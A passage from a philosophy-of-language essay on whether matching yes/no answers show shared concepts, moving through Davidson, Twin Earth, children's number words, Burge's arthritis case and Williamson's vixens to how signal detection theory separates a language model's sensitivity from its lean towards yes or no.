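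The third reading also gives a poor account of why Kurt answered as he did. Suppose the drizzle on day 7 was too fine to see through the glass, his curtains were closed on day 16, and a neighbour was hosing down the window on day 31. If "Es regnet" means that it is raining, these facts explain all three mistakes. They also let the interpreter predict another mistake the next time it rains while his curtains are closed. On the third reading, Kurt was right to say no on day 7 because it was day 7. But the date had nothing to do with his answer, and he would have said no in the same drizzle on day 8.

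Kurt's actions other than his answers are evidence too. Hopkins, in *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and the Methodology of Interpretation*, argues that we couldn't rely on people's utterances to show what they believe unless we had an independent way to find out, and that their other actions provide one. Suppose Kurt picks up an umbrella on day 31, and on day 16 goes out without one and comes straight back for it. This makes sense if he was wrong about the rain on both days. If he was right on both days, as the third reading implies, it is hard to see why he needed an umbrella on day 31 or was surprised on day 16. Whether he takes an umbrella also depends on what he wants, since he might not mind getting wet, so the interpreter has to work that out as well.

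The reading "From here it looks as if it is raining" is a more serious rival. It also makes Kurt right on all 40 days, and it predicts his future answers as well as the first reading does when we add the facts about drizzle, curtains and hoses. Choosing between the two readings is a version of the disjunction problem, and the interpreter can't solve it by asking the same question at the same window.

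The interpreter can use the rest of Kurt's language to test the rival reading. Kurt says yes to "Es regnet in Hamburg" in a room without windows, after a phone call from his sister. When he opens the curtains on day 16, he says that he was wrong. To keep the rival reading, the interpreter would have to reinterpret "in Hamburg" and "wrong", and then every other sentence that contains those words. Quine's example of rabbit parts suggests that a clever enough interpreter might manage something like this.

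Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, accepts that several complete theories may fit everything a speaker could say or do. He compares them to weighing things in pounds and in kilos, which give different numbers for the same facts. The interpreter may use any of them, as long as she doesn't switch halfway through. The comparison works for Quine's reinterpretations of "Flopsy is white", which leave every sentence true or false as before. It doesn't work for the two readings of "Es regnet", because one makes Kurt wrong on day 31 and the other makes him right, whereas switching from pounds to kilos never changes which of two parcels is heavier. So Davidson needs reasons for thinking that the rain reading is right, and the best are Kurt's other sentences and actions.

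### Shared causes and triangulation

Following the principle of charity, the interpreter takes Kurt's simplest beliefs to be about what causes them, but each belief has many causes. When it rains, low pressure brings clouds, the clouds produce rain, the drops reflect light, and the light stimulates Kurt's eyes. Quine tied meaning to the last of these causes, the stimulation, and Davidson tied it to the rain.

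The difference matters when the same stimulation comes from different sources. If Max has spent his whole life in a film studio where pipes in the ceiling imitate German weather perfectly, his nerve endings react just as Kurt's do. On Quine's original account, his "Es regnet" therefore has the same stimulus meaning as Kurt's. A linguist who relied on this would translate it as "It is raining", and Max would have been wrong about the weather all his life. For Davidson, Max's sentence is about the water from the pipes, so Max is usually right.

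This does not yet explain why Kurt's belief is about the rain, and not about the light at his eyes or the low pressure over the Atlantic. Davidson explains this by analogy with triangulation. Surveyors locate a distant tower by taking bearings on it from two places and finding where the lines cross. In Davidson's analogy, the two places correspond to two creatures that respond to the same thing and to each other.

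Suppose a father is teaching his daughter the word "rain". He finds the occasions on which she says it similar to one another, and he smiles when she says it on an occasion he also calls rainy. She responds to the weather and to his smiles, and he responds to the weather and to her sounds. Their nerves are stimulated separately, but the rain affects them both, so Davidson concludes that her word is about the rain. Low pressure also affects them both, but through the rain, so we have to look for the nearest cause they share. Even the nearest shared cause doesn't determine whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

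Davidson also uses triangulation to explain how anyone comes to have the idea of a mistake. Suppose Ana has learned to expect rain when Bea says "rain". One day Bea says it, Ana looks outside, and the street is dry. Their reactions no longer match, which gives them a reason to distinguish what Bea said from how things are. Either of them may be wrong. According to Davidson, agreement "creates the space for" the application of truth but doesn't define it. Unlike Kripke's Wittgenstein, he denies that Bea has to use words as other people do. She could call rain "snurf" and still mean something by it, as long as someone else understood her.

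It is less clear that error requires a second creature. A dog that hears a tin opening and runs to an empty bowl also has a failed expectation, with no one else involved. Davidson could reply that the dog doesn't think of itself as having been wrong, but he says the same about animals that do respond to each other. Some monkeys make different sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and those that hear the sounds climb, hide or run accordingly. Davidson doesn't credit these monkeys with judgements, because he thinks only creatures with language can grasp that a belief may be true or false. If failed expectations don't give the monkeys the idea of a mistake, Ana and Bea can't get that idea from their mismatch alone. It must depend mostly on language, and Davidson says little about how creatures that lack the idea could acquire it along with their first sentences.

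### Whether charity assumes what it should show

The interpreter chose to read "Es regnet" as "It is raining" partly because this made Kurt right on 37 days. She can't then present those 37 correct answers as a discovery about how reliable he is, because they result partly from how she chose the translation.

Even with charity, an interpreter can't read every speaker as mostly right. If Kurt had tossed coins to choose his answers, she would have found no sensible reading that made most of them correct. So the 40 answers show that his assents depend on something she can recognise. But without charity, they don't show that he judges it correctly, since he could be consistently wrong about it.

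Davidson replies that charity isn't a generous guess about Kurt that might turn out to be false. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a speaker's beliefs about the world are mostly false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a speaker's simplest beliefs are about depends on what regularly causes them.
2. If rain regularly causes Kurt to hold "Es regnet" true, then the belief he expresses with it is that it is raining.
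3. That belief is true whenever its usual cause is present.
4. If something other than rain regularly caused the belief, it would be a belief about that instead. If nothing did, it wouldn't be about anything, and Kurt would have nothing to be wrong about.
5. So a speaker's simplest beliefs can't be systematically false.

The same argument applies to the interpreter, which answers the worry that she and Kurt might agree only because they share a delusion. Davidson admits that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so "most of Kurt's beliefs are true" has no clear meaning. He prefers to say that we should presume a belief true if it fits with a large body of the speaker's other beliefs. Particular beliefs can still be false, but on his view Kurt can be wrong about rain on day 31 only because he has so often been right about it.

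Some critics think that Davidson confuses what an interpreter has to assume with what is true of the speaker. Archaeologists who date a coin by the layer of soil they found it in have to assume that nobody has disturbed the layer, but that doesn't prove that nobody has. Davidson can resist the comparison because he holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, thinks that Davidson draws conclusions about the mind from considerations about language and interpretation because of a persistent bias. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter can't reach her goal with the limited data Davidson allows her. If that is right, Kurt may mean something definite that she could never establish, and charity would be only a rule for making the best of poor evidence.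 The argument from causes is less vulnerable to this criticism, because its first step concerns what beliefs are about and doesn't mention interpreters. But Davidson relies on a second person to settle which of a belief's causes determines what it is about.

The most damaging objection to Davidson's argument is that, even if it is entirely right, it covers very little. Suppose someone drugs Kurt tonight and moves him to Max's studio. Tomorrow he will still mean rain by "Es regnet", because his past experience of rain gave the sentence its meaning. He will say yes to it whenever the pipes are on, and be wrong every time. An engineer with the timetable for the pipes could predict all his answers. Davidson allows for this when he says that a brain fed false experiences by a computer can't be radically deceived "for long". Kurt's memories of Hamburg and his belief that rain is wet would still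 be true, but the engineer's predictions aren't about either.

A person can also be regularly wrong about one kind of thing in ordinary surroundings. Davidson describes someone who knows that guanacos aren't llamas, but who regularly says yes to "That's a guanaco" when he sees a llama. Because of his other words and concepts, such as *llama*, *camel* and *animal*, his belief is about guanacos, so each of these answers is false. An observer could still predict them perfectly. If Davidson's argument is sound, the observer with the colour chips knows before Ana's first answer that her simplest beliefs, if she has any beliefs at all, can't be mostly false. But he doesn't know whether her beliefs about which chips are green are among the true ones, and he can't find out by predicting 98 of her answers.

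## Same answers with different concepts, and different answers with the same concept

Ana and Bea could say yes to exactly the same chips without sharing the concept green, or disagree about most of the chips and still share it. Some examples are philosophers' stories, and others come from experiments with small children and with large groups of adults.

### Twin Earth

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet that matches ours in almost every detail and has a duplicate of every person on Earth. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks, tastes and behaves like water, but has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H2O. People there speak what sounds like English, and they call this liquid "water".

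Oscar lives on Earth in 1750 and has a duplicate on Twin Earth. Nobody on either planet knows the chemical structure of the liquid they call "water". Any scene that would lead Oscar to say yes to "Is that water?" would lead his duplicate to say yes too, and both would say yes to a glass of either planet's liquid. So the sentence has the same stimulus meaning for both men, and an observer who could predict one of them could predict the other.

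Putnam argues that Oscar and his duplicate still mean different things by "water". Each uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in his own rivers, which is H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his duplicate. If Oscar woke up on Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be wrong, although nobody in 1750 could have shown him why. Putnam was writing about words, and later philosophers extended the argument to thoughts and concepts.

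Oscar can't have an exact duplicate on a planet without H2O, because more than half of his body is water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. On his Twin Earth, people make pots and pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and only experts could tell the two metals apart.

A critic could reply that in 1750 "water" applied to any liquid that looked and behaved in a certain way, so both men had one concept that covered H2O and XYZ. What people say when they learn more gives some evidence about whether that is right. If chemists tell Oscar that the liquid in his glass is a different substance from the one in the rivers at home, he may say "Then it wasn't water", just as people say their ring wasn't gold when it turns out to be brass. Or he may say "So there are two kinds of water".

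Putnam himself mentions jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. When chemists discovered in the nineteenth century that these were different, people went on calling both jade. It is hard to see how an observer could have predicted this from their earlier answers. Before the discovery, there may have been no fact about whether "jade" covered one mineral or both.

An observer who knew every answer that Oscar and his duplicate would take back still couldn't tell them apart. Each would withdraw his yes if he learned that the liquid in front of him differed from the liquid at home. Both men have this disposition, and it leads them to different verdicts on the same glass only because they come from different planets. So if Putnam is right, what a speaker means can't consist only in what he would say in response to each stimulation of his senses, though it could still consist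 in his dispositions together with his surroundings. His answers are still evidence of what he means, provided the observer knows where he learned the word. Davidson's interpreter knows this, so she can tell that Max, in his film studio, is talking about water from the pipes.

### Children who can count but can't give five

Leo is three years old. When an adult asks him how many toy fish are on the table, he points to each one, says "one, two, three, four, five", and answers "five". He does equally well with four fish or six. An observer who counted the fish could predict all of Leo's answers. But when the adult asks Leo for five fish, he grabs a handful and hands over three.

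The American psychologist Karen Wynn made this gap famous in two papers from 1990 and 1992. In her main test, now called the Give-N task, she gave children a bowl full of objects and asked for various numbers of them, as Le Corre (2018) describes in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*. Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* that Wynn found two kinds of children. "Counters", mostly older than three and a half, counted out the objects and did about as well with large numbers as with small ones. "Grabbers", mostly younger, gave the right number only up to one, two or three, and took an arbitrary handful for anything larger.

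Some grabbers could count the objects they had handed over and reach five. But when the experimenter said she had wanted four and asked them to fix it, they often couldn't. They did understand that she was asking for objects. Most of the two-and-a-half-year-olds handed over a single object when Wynn asked for one, according to Condry (2008).

Leo can answer "How many?" correctly by following the rule "repeat the last word of your count", without knowing that this word gives the size of the whole group. Le Corre reports that children sometimes repeat the last word even after they have badly miscounted, for example by skipping objects or counting some twice. They also sometimes take the last word to describe the last object. *How Counting Represents* describes a study of 73 children aged two to four. Those who could give the right number of objects for only some of the number words they recited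 were still good at the counting procedure, and many of them knew that the last word was the right answer to "How many?".

Losing track while picking up the fish can't be the whole explanation for mistakes like Leo's, because children also have trouble with number words when they only have to point. In *Linguistic cues in the acquisition of number words*, Bloom and Wynn describe a test that Wynn gave to children between two and a half and three and a half over seven months. She showed each child two pictures and asked, for example, "Can you show me the four fish?" If one picture showed a single fish and the other showed four, even the youngest children chose correctly. They knew that "four" was a number word and that it didn't mean one. But if the pictures showed four fish and five fish, children could go on guessing for nearly another year.

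A newer version of the pointing test gives a slightly more favourable result. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, tested 143 children aged three years and nine months on average. They found the largest number each child could reliably give, then showed 16 pairs of pictures with up to 20 objects. The children chose correctly 88% of the time when at least one of the two numbers was within the range they could give. When the smaller number was one or two above that range, they chose correctly 57% of the time. When it was further above, they scored 51%, no better than chance. So Leo may know something about "four" before he can hand over four fish, which suggests that children acquire number concepts gradually. But the 57% is only slightly above chance and comes from only a few questions per child.

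Researchers also disagree about how to score the original task. Wege and colleagues reviewed 210 articles with data from more than 15,000 children. Some researchers credit a child with understanding counting if she can give four objects, while others require six or ten. Wynn concluded that once children grasp how counting works, they can give any number they can count to. Later studies, however, found children who could give five objects but not six or seven.

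Individual scores are also unreliable. *Introducing Mr. Three* reports that 129 children took the task twice, before and after a short training session, and only 67% got the same result both times. Among the other 42, more went down than up, so most of the changes were probably noise. These are good reasons to distrust the exact level Leo gets from one session, but they don't cast much doubt on the main finding, which many researchers have replicated in several languages.

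Leo's case shows that correct answers to one kind of question aren't enough for a shared concept. It doesn't refute the constitutive claim, because Leo differs from an adult in what he is disposed to do. An observer could discover this difference by testing him with a bowl of fish, but no such test would distinguish Oscar from his duplicate.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is painful and that he has it in his wrists and fingers, and most of his other beliefs about it are true. He tells his doctor that he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. She replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, but he takes her word for it and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

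Before this conversation, the doctor and the patient would have given opposite answers to "Can people have arthritis in the thigh?" Burge thinks they still share the concept of arthritis. Sharing the concept explains why the doctor's remark contradicts what the patient believed and why the patient gives up that belief.

Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints that includes some pains in the thigh. There, he says the same words to his doctor and is right. Burge concludes that the patient has a different concept in that community, although nothing inside him is different. The example counts against both inferences, because the patient disagrees with his real doctor although they share a concept, and he would give the same answers in the other community with a different concept.

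The patient defers to his doctor, letting her decide how the word applies. Deference is common. Like Ana, Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought that his word "elm" still meant elm because other people knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. *Avoiding Conflict* traces it to the ordinary division of labour, since people who know more about a subject usually know more about its words.

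The patient may instead have had a concept of his own, *arthritis-or-something-similar-in-the-thigh*, which he applied without error, and been wrong only about what the English word means. His deference doesn't rule this out, because he will stop saying that he has arthritis in his thigh either way. It helps more to ask him about his earlier remark. If he says "I was wrong, it hasn't spread", he is taking back a belief about his illness. If he says "I see, you don't call it that, but what I have in my fingers really has spread to my thigh", he has kept the belief and changed the word. Burge thinks that patients normally respond in the first way, and he is probably right.

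Burge thinks that a speaker's words sometimes don't mean what they mean in the community. Wikforss reports his example of someone who sincerely claims to have been drinking orangutans for breakfast. It makes more sense to take this speaker to mean orange juice than to credit him with a belief about apes. He too would accept correction, so deference alone doesn't give a speaker the community's concept. Enough of what the speaker says also has to make sense when interpreted with that concept.

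Burge says that the patient has an incomplete grasp of *arthritis*. Wikforss doubts that this description is helpful. If the patient means arthritis by "arthritis", someone who thinks he doesn't fully understand the word has to say what else full understanding requires. Being able to define the word can't be required, since people use many words well without being able to define them. On her view, the patient understands the word and has one false belief about the disease.

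### Whether having a concept requires any particular assent

The patient was wrong about a medical fact. Being wrong about a sentence such as "Every vixen is a female fox" may be different. Wikforss took her example of the three-year-old "adult" from the philosophers Grice and Strawson, who used it to show how the two cases may differ. If a neighbour says that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, we don't believe him, but the child could prove us wrong by explaining it. If he says that his three-year-old is an adult, and he isn't joking or speaking figuratively, we start to wonder what he means by "adult".

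Boghossian defends the idea behind this example in "Analyticity Reconsidered" (1996). He thinks a speaker means *and* by "and" because she is ready to make certain inferences, such as from "It is cold and wet" to "It is wet". A speaker who refused to make them would mean something else by the word. If he is right, nobody can both understand the basic principles of logic and reject them, which would help explain how people can know these principles without collecting evidence.

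The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has a similar view. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he argues that each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, she must find the inferences that Boghossian mentions compelling, without deriving them from anything more basic. Båve's condition for *and* is a less strict version of this, since it makes exceptions for odd beliefs and occasional slips. For colour concepts, Peacocke says a thinker must also be willing to make certain judgements based on how things look. So if Ana looked at a bright green chip in good light, thought nothing was amiss, and still refused to judge that it was green, she would not have the concept *green*.

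Williamson describes people who seem to understand a sentence but refuse the assent that understanding it supposedly requires. Besides Peter, who doubts that all vixens are vixens because he thinks there are none, he describes Stephen, who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" because of a theory about vague words. Suppose some distant ancestor of today's foxes was neither clearly a fox nor clearly something else. Stephen thinks "She is a vixen" is neither true nor false of this animal. He thinks the same of "If she is a vixen, then she is a vixen", because both of its parts are neither true nor false. He concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" isn't true. He may well be wrong, but he has thought more about the sentence than most people, and his use of "vixen" is otherwise normal.

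The word "if" provides a real example. Most people accept the rule that from "If P, then Q" and "P" they may infer "Q". The logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that this rule sometimes fails. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Carter, with another Republican, Anderson, far behind both. It was reasonable to believe these two sentences:

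- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

The rule then gives "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". That seemed false, because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost. Many logicians disagree with McGee about the rule, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if". Boghossian could answer that McGee still accepts the rule when Q doesn't itself contain an "if", and that understanding the word requires accepting only those cases. Williamson can reply that a speaker with a stranger theory might doubt the simple cases too, and that it is hard to see why she would stop understanding the word exactly when she began to doubt them.

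A defender of required assents could also say that Peter is disposed to accept the sentence but his theory masks the disposition, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Wikforss finds no evidence of such a disposition. Peter would presumably assent if he gave up his theory, but the same is true of any sentence that someone rejects because of his other beliefs.

Wikforss agrees with Williamson that no single sentence can serve as a test of understanding. But she thinks he goes too far in claiming that there are no constitutive links of any kind between understanding and assent. In Williamson's view, a person understands a word if they take part fluently enough in a community's practice of using it.

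Wikforss raises two problems for Williamson's view that speakers share a concept through contact with the same practice. First, people who have never had any contact with one another can share a concept, as Williamson accepts, so contact with the same practice can't explain what sharing a concept is. Second, the practice he has in mind is that of people who speak the same language. To say which people those are, we need to know when two speakers mean the same by their words, which is what the view was supposed to explain.

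She also points out that Williamson gives each of his speakers a background story, as he does with Peter. In his version of Grice and Strawson's example, the speaker explains away the evidence by supposing that polluted water slows development, or that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen so they can vote. Williamson says these stories only make the speaker easier to understand, and that someone could give the same deviant answers without any theory. But then a woman could deny for no reason that vixens are female foxes and still understand the word "vixen", which few people would accept.

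This last argument seems decisive against the strongest version of Williamson's view. If the background story made no difference to meaning, someone who had spent enough time talking to English speakers could use "vixen" in any way at all and still mean vixen. The weak point in Wikforss's own position is that she doesn't say how much oddity is too much. She expects the answer to involve something like Davidson's principle of charity.

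### What each view implies about the cases

| View | Oscar and his duplicate | Leo | The patient | Stephen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker's own dispositions fix meaning, whatever the surroundings. | They share a concept. | He lacks *five*. | He has a wider concept and applies it correctly. | He has *vixen* if he applies it to the right animals. |
| Burge | They have different concepts. | He may have *five* and grasp it incompletely. | He has *arthritis* and grasps it incompletely. | He has *vixen*. |
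| Boghossian and Peacocke | Their view leaves this open. | He lacks *five* if having it requires applying it to the right groups. | He has *arthritis* unless it requires knowing that only joints have it. | He lacks some concept in the sentence, if it is one he must accept. |
| Williamson | They have different concepts. | He has *five* if he takes part in counting fluently enough. | He has *arthritis*. | He has *vixen* and understands it fully. |
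| Wikforss | Her view leaves this open. | He lacks *five* if too little of what he does makes sense on that reading. | He has *arthritis* and understands it. | He has *vixen* and understands it. |

Leo is an awkward case for Burge and Williamson. He talks with people who know what "five" means, counts along with them, and will let them correct him. If that is enough to share their concept, he means five by "five" and just doesn't know which number it is. Putnam set a minimum for acquiring a word, which Leo might not meet. As Wikforss notes, Putnam thought nobody has acquired the word "tiger" without some of the standard beliefs about tigers, such as that they have stripes. But the corresponding minimum for "five" isn't clear. Leo already knows that it is a number word and that it doesn't mean the number one.

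The way Leo and the patient respond to correction helps to distinguish them. Once the patient learns from the doctor that arthritis affects only joints, he can apply the concept correctly straight away, for example by withdrawing his claim about his thigh and asking about his knee. When an adult tells Leo that he hasn't handed over five fish, he doesn't know whether to add some or take some away. This suggests that the patient lacked a piece of information, while Leo lacks an ability that *five* requires.

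### How much ordinary people's concepts differ

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that at least ten to thirty variants of a concept exist in a population, even for ordinary nouns, and that people are mostly unaware of this.

Marti and colleagues' first experiment had 1,799 participants in the United States. Half judged similarities among ten animals, and the other half among ten politicians. Each person was assigned one target, such as *finch*, and chose which of two others was more similar to it, for example a whale or a penguin. They saw all 36 pairs twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice.

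People gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs. If everyone had the same concept and answers varied only because of slips, two people should agree about as often as one person gives the same answer twice. The paper reports that two people agreed only 50% of the time on average, and between 33% and 62% for particular words. These figures are hard to interpret. If a share *p* of a large group chooses the first of two options, two people picked at random will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. The 33% figure must therefore come from some stricter measure than how often two people agree.

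The estimate of how many variants exist comes from a statistical model that sorts people into groups, and doesn't depend on that figure. The model favours a small number of groups, but also groups whose members answer alike, and it allows for inconsistency in each person's own answers. With up to 100 people per word, the estimate was 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians.

To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists developed for counting species. If *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ is the number with two, the basic version is:

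estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose 100 people fall into nine groups, of which three have one member and two have two. The estimated total number of groups is 9 + 0.99 × 9/4, or about 11. Groups with only one member raise the estimate because they suggest that other rare groups have no members in the sample. With a refined version of this formula, the estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per word. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

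People greatly overestimated how many others agreed with them. For most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of people would share their answer, regardless of how many actually did. Most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody gave the same answer. Their guesses were higher only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

A second experiment, with 1,000 participants, used yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", so it measured something closer to assent. Each participant judged two animals or two politicians on 105 features. The model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

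Whether these are differences in concepts depends on what a concept is. According to Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the researchers sidestepped this debate. If a person's concept of a seal is all the features she associates with seals, then people who disagree about whether seals are graceful have slightly different concepts. But if a concept is what someone uses to judge that an animal is a seal, two people can share it and disagree about gracefulness, much as Burge's patient and his doctor disagreed about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh. As Davidson saw, assent depends on both meaning and belief, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have differed over what words like "interesting" mean rather than in how they think of the person or animal.

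The first reading is hard to accept in the case of the politicians. If two voters who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting had deeply different concepts of him, it would be hard to say that they were disagreeing about him at all. The number of groups also depends on how many questions the researchers ask, and Marti and colleagues expect a longer test to reveal more variants. With enough questions about seals, nearly everyone would be in a group of their own, but people could still tell one another that there is a seal on the beach.

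A different task could separate the two readings better. The researchers could show participants photographs of seals, sea lions, otters and walruses and ask which ones are seals. People who disagreed about gracefulness but chose the same photographs would share the concept in the sense that matters for classifying animals. If they chose differently, a zoologist could tell them that sea lions have visible ear flaps and seals don't. A participant who then took back her answer about a sea lion would be treating it as a mistake about seals. It would be better evidence of a different concept if she accepted the facts but still insisted that seals, as she understood them, had always included sea lions.

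## What a language model's yes or no measures

Researchers who ask a language model "Is a finch smart?" first have to decide what counts as its answer, whereas a psychologist who asks a person can write down the one answer they give.

The simplest method is to record the word the program picks. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, "no" 0.40, and everything else 0.05. If the program draws words at random according to these probabilities, about 55 runs in 100 will produce "yes". If it always takes the most probable word, all 100 will. A single recorded "yes" therefore doesn't show whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99.

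Researchers can read the probabilities instead. These come close to measuring a disposition to assent, because they describe what the program would produce if someone ran it, but they hold for only one wording of the question. The first piece of a reply can also mislead, since a reply that begins with "No" may turn out to be "No doubt about it, finches are smart." *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the probabilities of first pieces with the full replies of models trained to follow instructions, and found that the two often disagreed. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the full replies were also more stable when the wording of a question changed. For models that write out their reasoning first, Zheng, Cao and colleagues point out in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) that the probability of the final word reflects only the one line of reasoning that the program happened to produce.

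The strictest option is to count only answers that stay the same across several wordings. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), for example, treats a model as knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question only if it answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. Because different words can express the same judgement, a stable answer is better evidence of a judgement than a single word is. But researchers have to decide which wordings mean the same thing, and a model can fail because it misread one.

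The three measures can give different results. With the figures above, one run may produce "no" although the probabilities favour "yes". If the model also outputs "yes" to "Is it false that a finch is smart?", it has no stable answer.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether to test a language model's grasp of grammar by asking it questions or by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences. The linguist Vittoria Dentella and her colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that the answers were unstable and tended towards yes. Jennifer Hu and her colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences, such as a correct one and a nearly identical one with a mistake, and found that these matched human judgements well. Dentella's side objected that people had been given a question to answer and the models had not. Those models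 are now several generations old, but the objection still applies, because giving the better sentence a higher probability is not the same as assenting to it.

None of these measures makes a model hard to predict. If the model always picks the most probable word, anyone with a copy can run it first and predict nearly every answer without knowing what a finch is, like the observer who copied last month's table of Ana's answers.

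### Separating sensitivity from bias

Suppose researchers put 100 true and 100 false statements to a model, and it says yes to 90 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. It answers 130 of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy is 65%. An observer who predicts that it will always answer correctly is therefore right 65% of the time, while one who ignores the statements and always predicts "yes" is right 75% of the time.

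Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a response bias like this from the ability to tell true from false. The theory assumes that each statement seems true to some degree, that true statements seem truer on average, and that the answer is yes whenever the degree passes some threshold. If the degrees follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the answers:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
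- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true statements that get a yes, and F is the share of false ones that do. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Here z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, which gives a sensitivity of 1.03 and a criterion of −0.77. A negative criterion means the threshold for yes is low.

The table compares this model with four others. For the last column, researchers ask the model about each statement and its negation, and give credit only if it answers both correctly. The figures are calculated on the assumption that the two answers are independent.

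| | Yes to true statements | Yes to false statements | Accuracy | d′ | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | 36% |
| Equal sensitivity, leaning towards no | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | 36% |
| Equal sensitivity, no lean | 69.6% | 30.4% | 69.6% | 1.03 | 48% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

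(The formula for d′ breaks down at 100%, so researchers first adjust such rates slightly, which gives 0.)

Scoring by pairs gives a model credit only when it judges both members of a pair correctly. Exactly one member of each pair is true, so a model that always says yes scores zero. But scoring by pairs doesn't separate sensitivity from bias, since the first and third models in the table are equally sensitive but score 36% and 48%.

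Separating sensitivity from the criterion assumes that a push towards one answer shifts the criterion but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models by changing their prompts. In the 14 comparisons where neither answer was close to its limit, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity only three times. So the theory fits fairly well, but the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a model that leans towards yes under one prompt may not under another. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to whether models refuse a request.

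### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested for it in two versions of Llama, a Mistral, a Gemma and GPT-4o. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid. Braun phrased each question in five ways. For a contract clause, these included a choice between "Valid" and "Void", and the questions "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

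In English, all five models chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no", with increases of 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose it for 1,265 of 3,394 questions in the two-option form and answered "no" to 2,145 of the same 3,394 in the yes-or-no form. Four of the five models also gave more no's for "Do you disagree?", and Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it implies. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

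But Braun compared the no's to "Do you disagree?" with how often models had chosen the *second* option, although saying no to that question means choosing the first. His counts allow a better comparison. A consistent answerer says yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the two rates of yes should add up to 100%. For the larger Llama they were 38% and 92%, which makes 130%. The totals for the smaller Llama, the Mistral and the Gemma were between 120% and 128%, and GPT-4o's was 98%. By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards yes. They may have misread "disagree", so this doesn't establish a general lean towards yes either. But the direction of a lean can depend on the comparison researchers choose.

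In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that the direction also varies between models. They gave 29 models 14,320 short English problems about words like "might" and "probably". One problem states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is no. Negated versions ask "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer.

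Hasan and colleagues measured bias as a model's accuracy when the correct answer was yes minus its accuracy when the correct answer was no. A model that always says yes scores +1, and one that always says no scores −1. Fifteen models had positive scores and 14 had negative scores. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored +0.84, but a larger one scored −0.57. Larger models were less biased on average in three of the four families that came in several sizes.

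Hasan and colleagues also score each model by the worse of those two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. Only nine of the 29 models scored above the 50% expected from coin flips, and they take this as evidence that most of the others answer from habit. That is fair for the smallest Qwen, whose floor was under 10%. But a model can fall below 50% just because its threshold is in the wrong place. The model in the table above gets only 40% of the false statements right, although it clearly distinguishes them from true ones. In the study, the smallest Gemma 4 model said yes to 45% of the valid inferences and fewer than 1% of the invalid ones on questions without negation. Its floor there is 45%, but its sensitivity is at least 2.3, more than double that of the model in the table. A low floor is a reason not to rely on a model's yes and no as they stand, but it doesn't show that the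 answers don't depend on the question.

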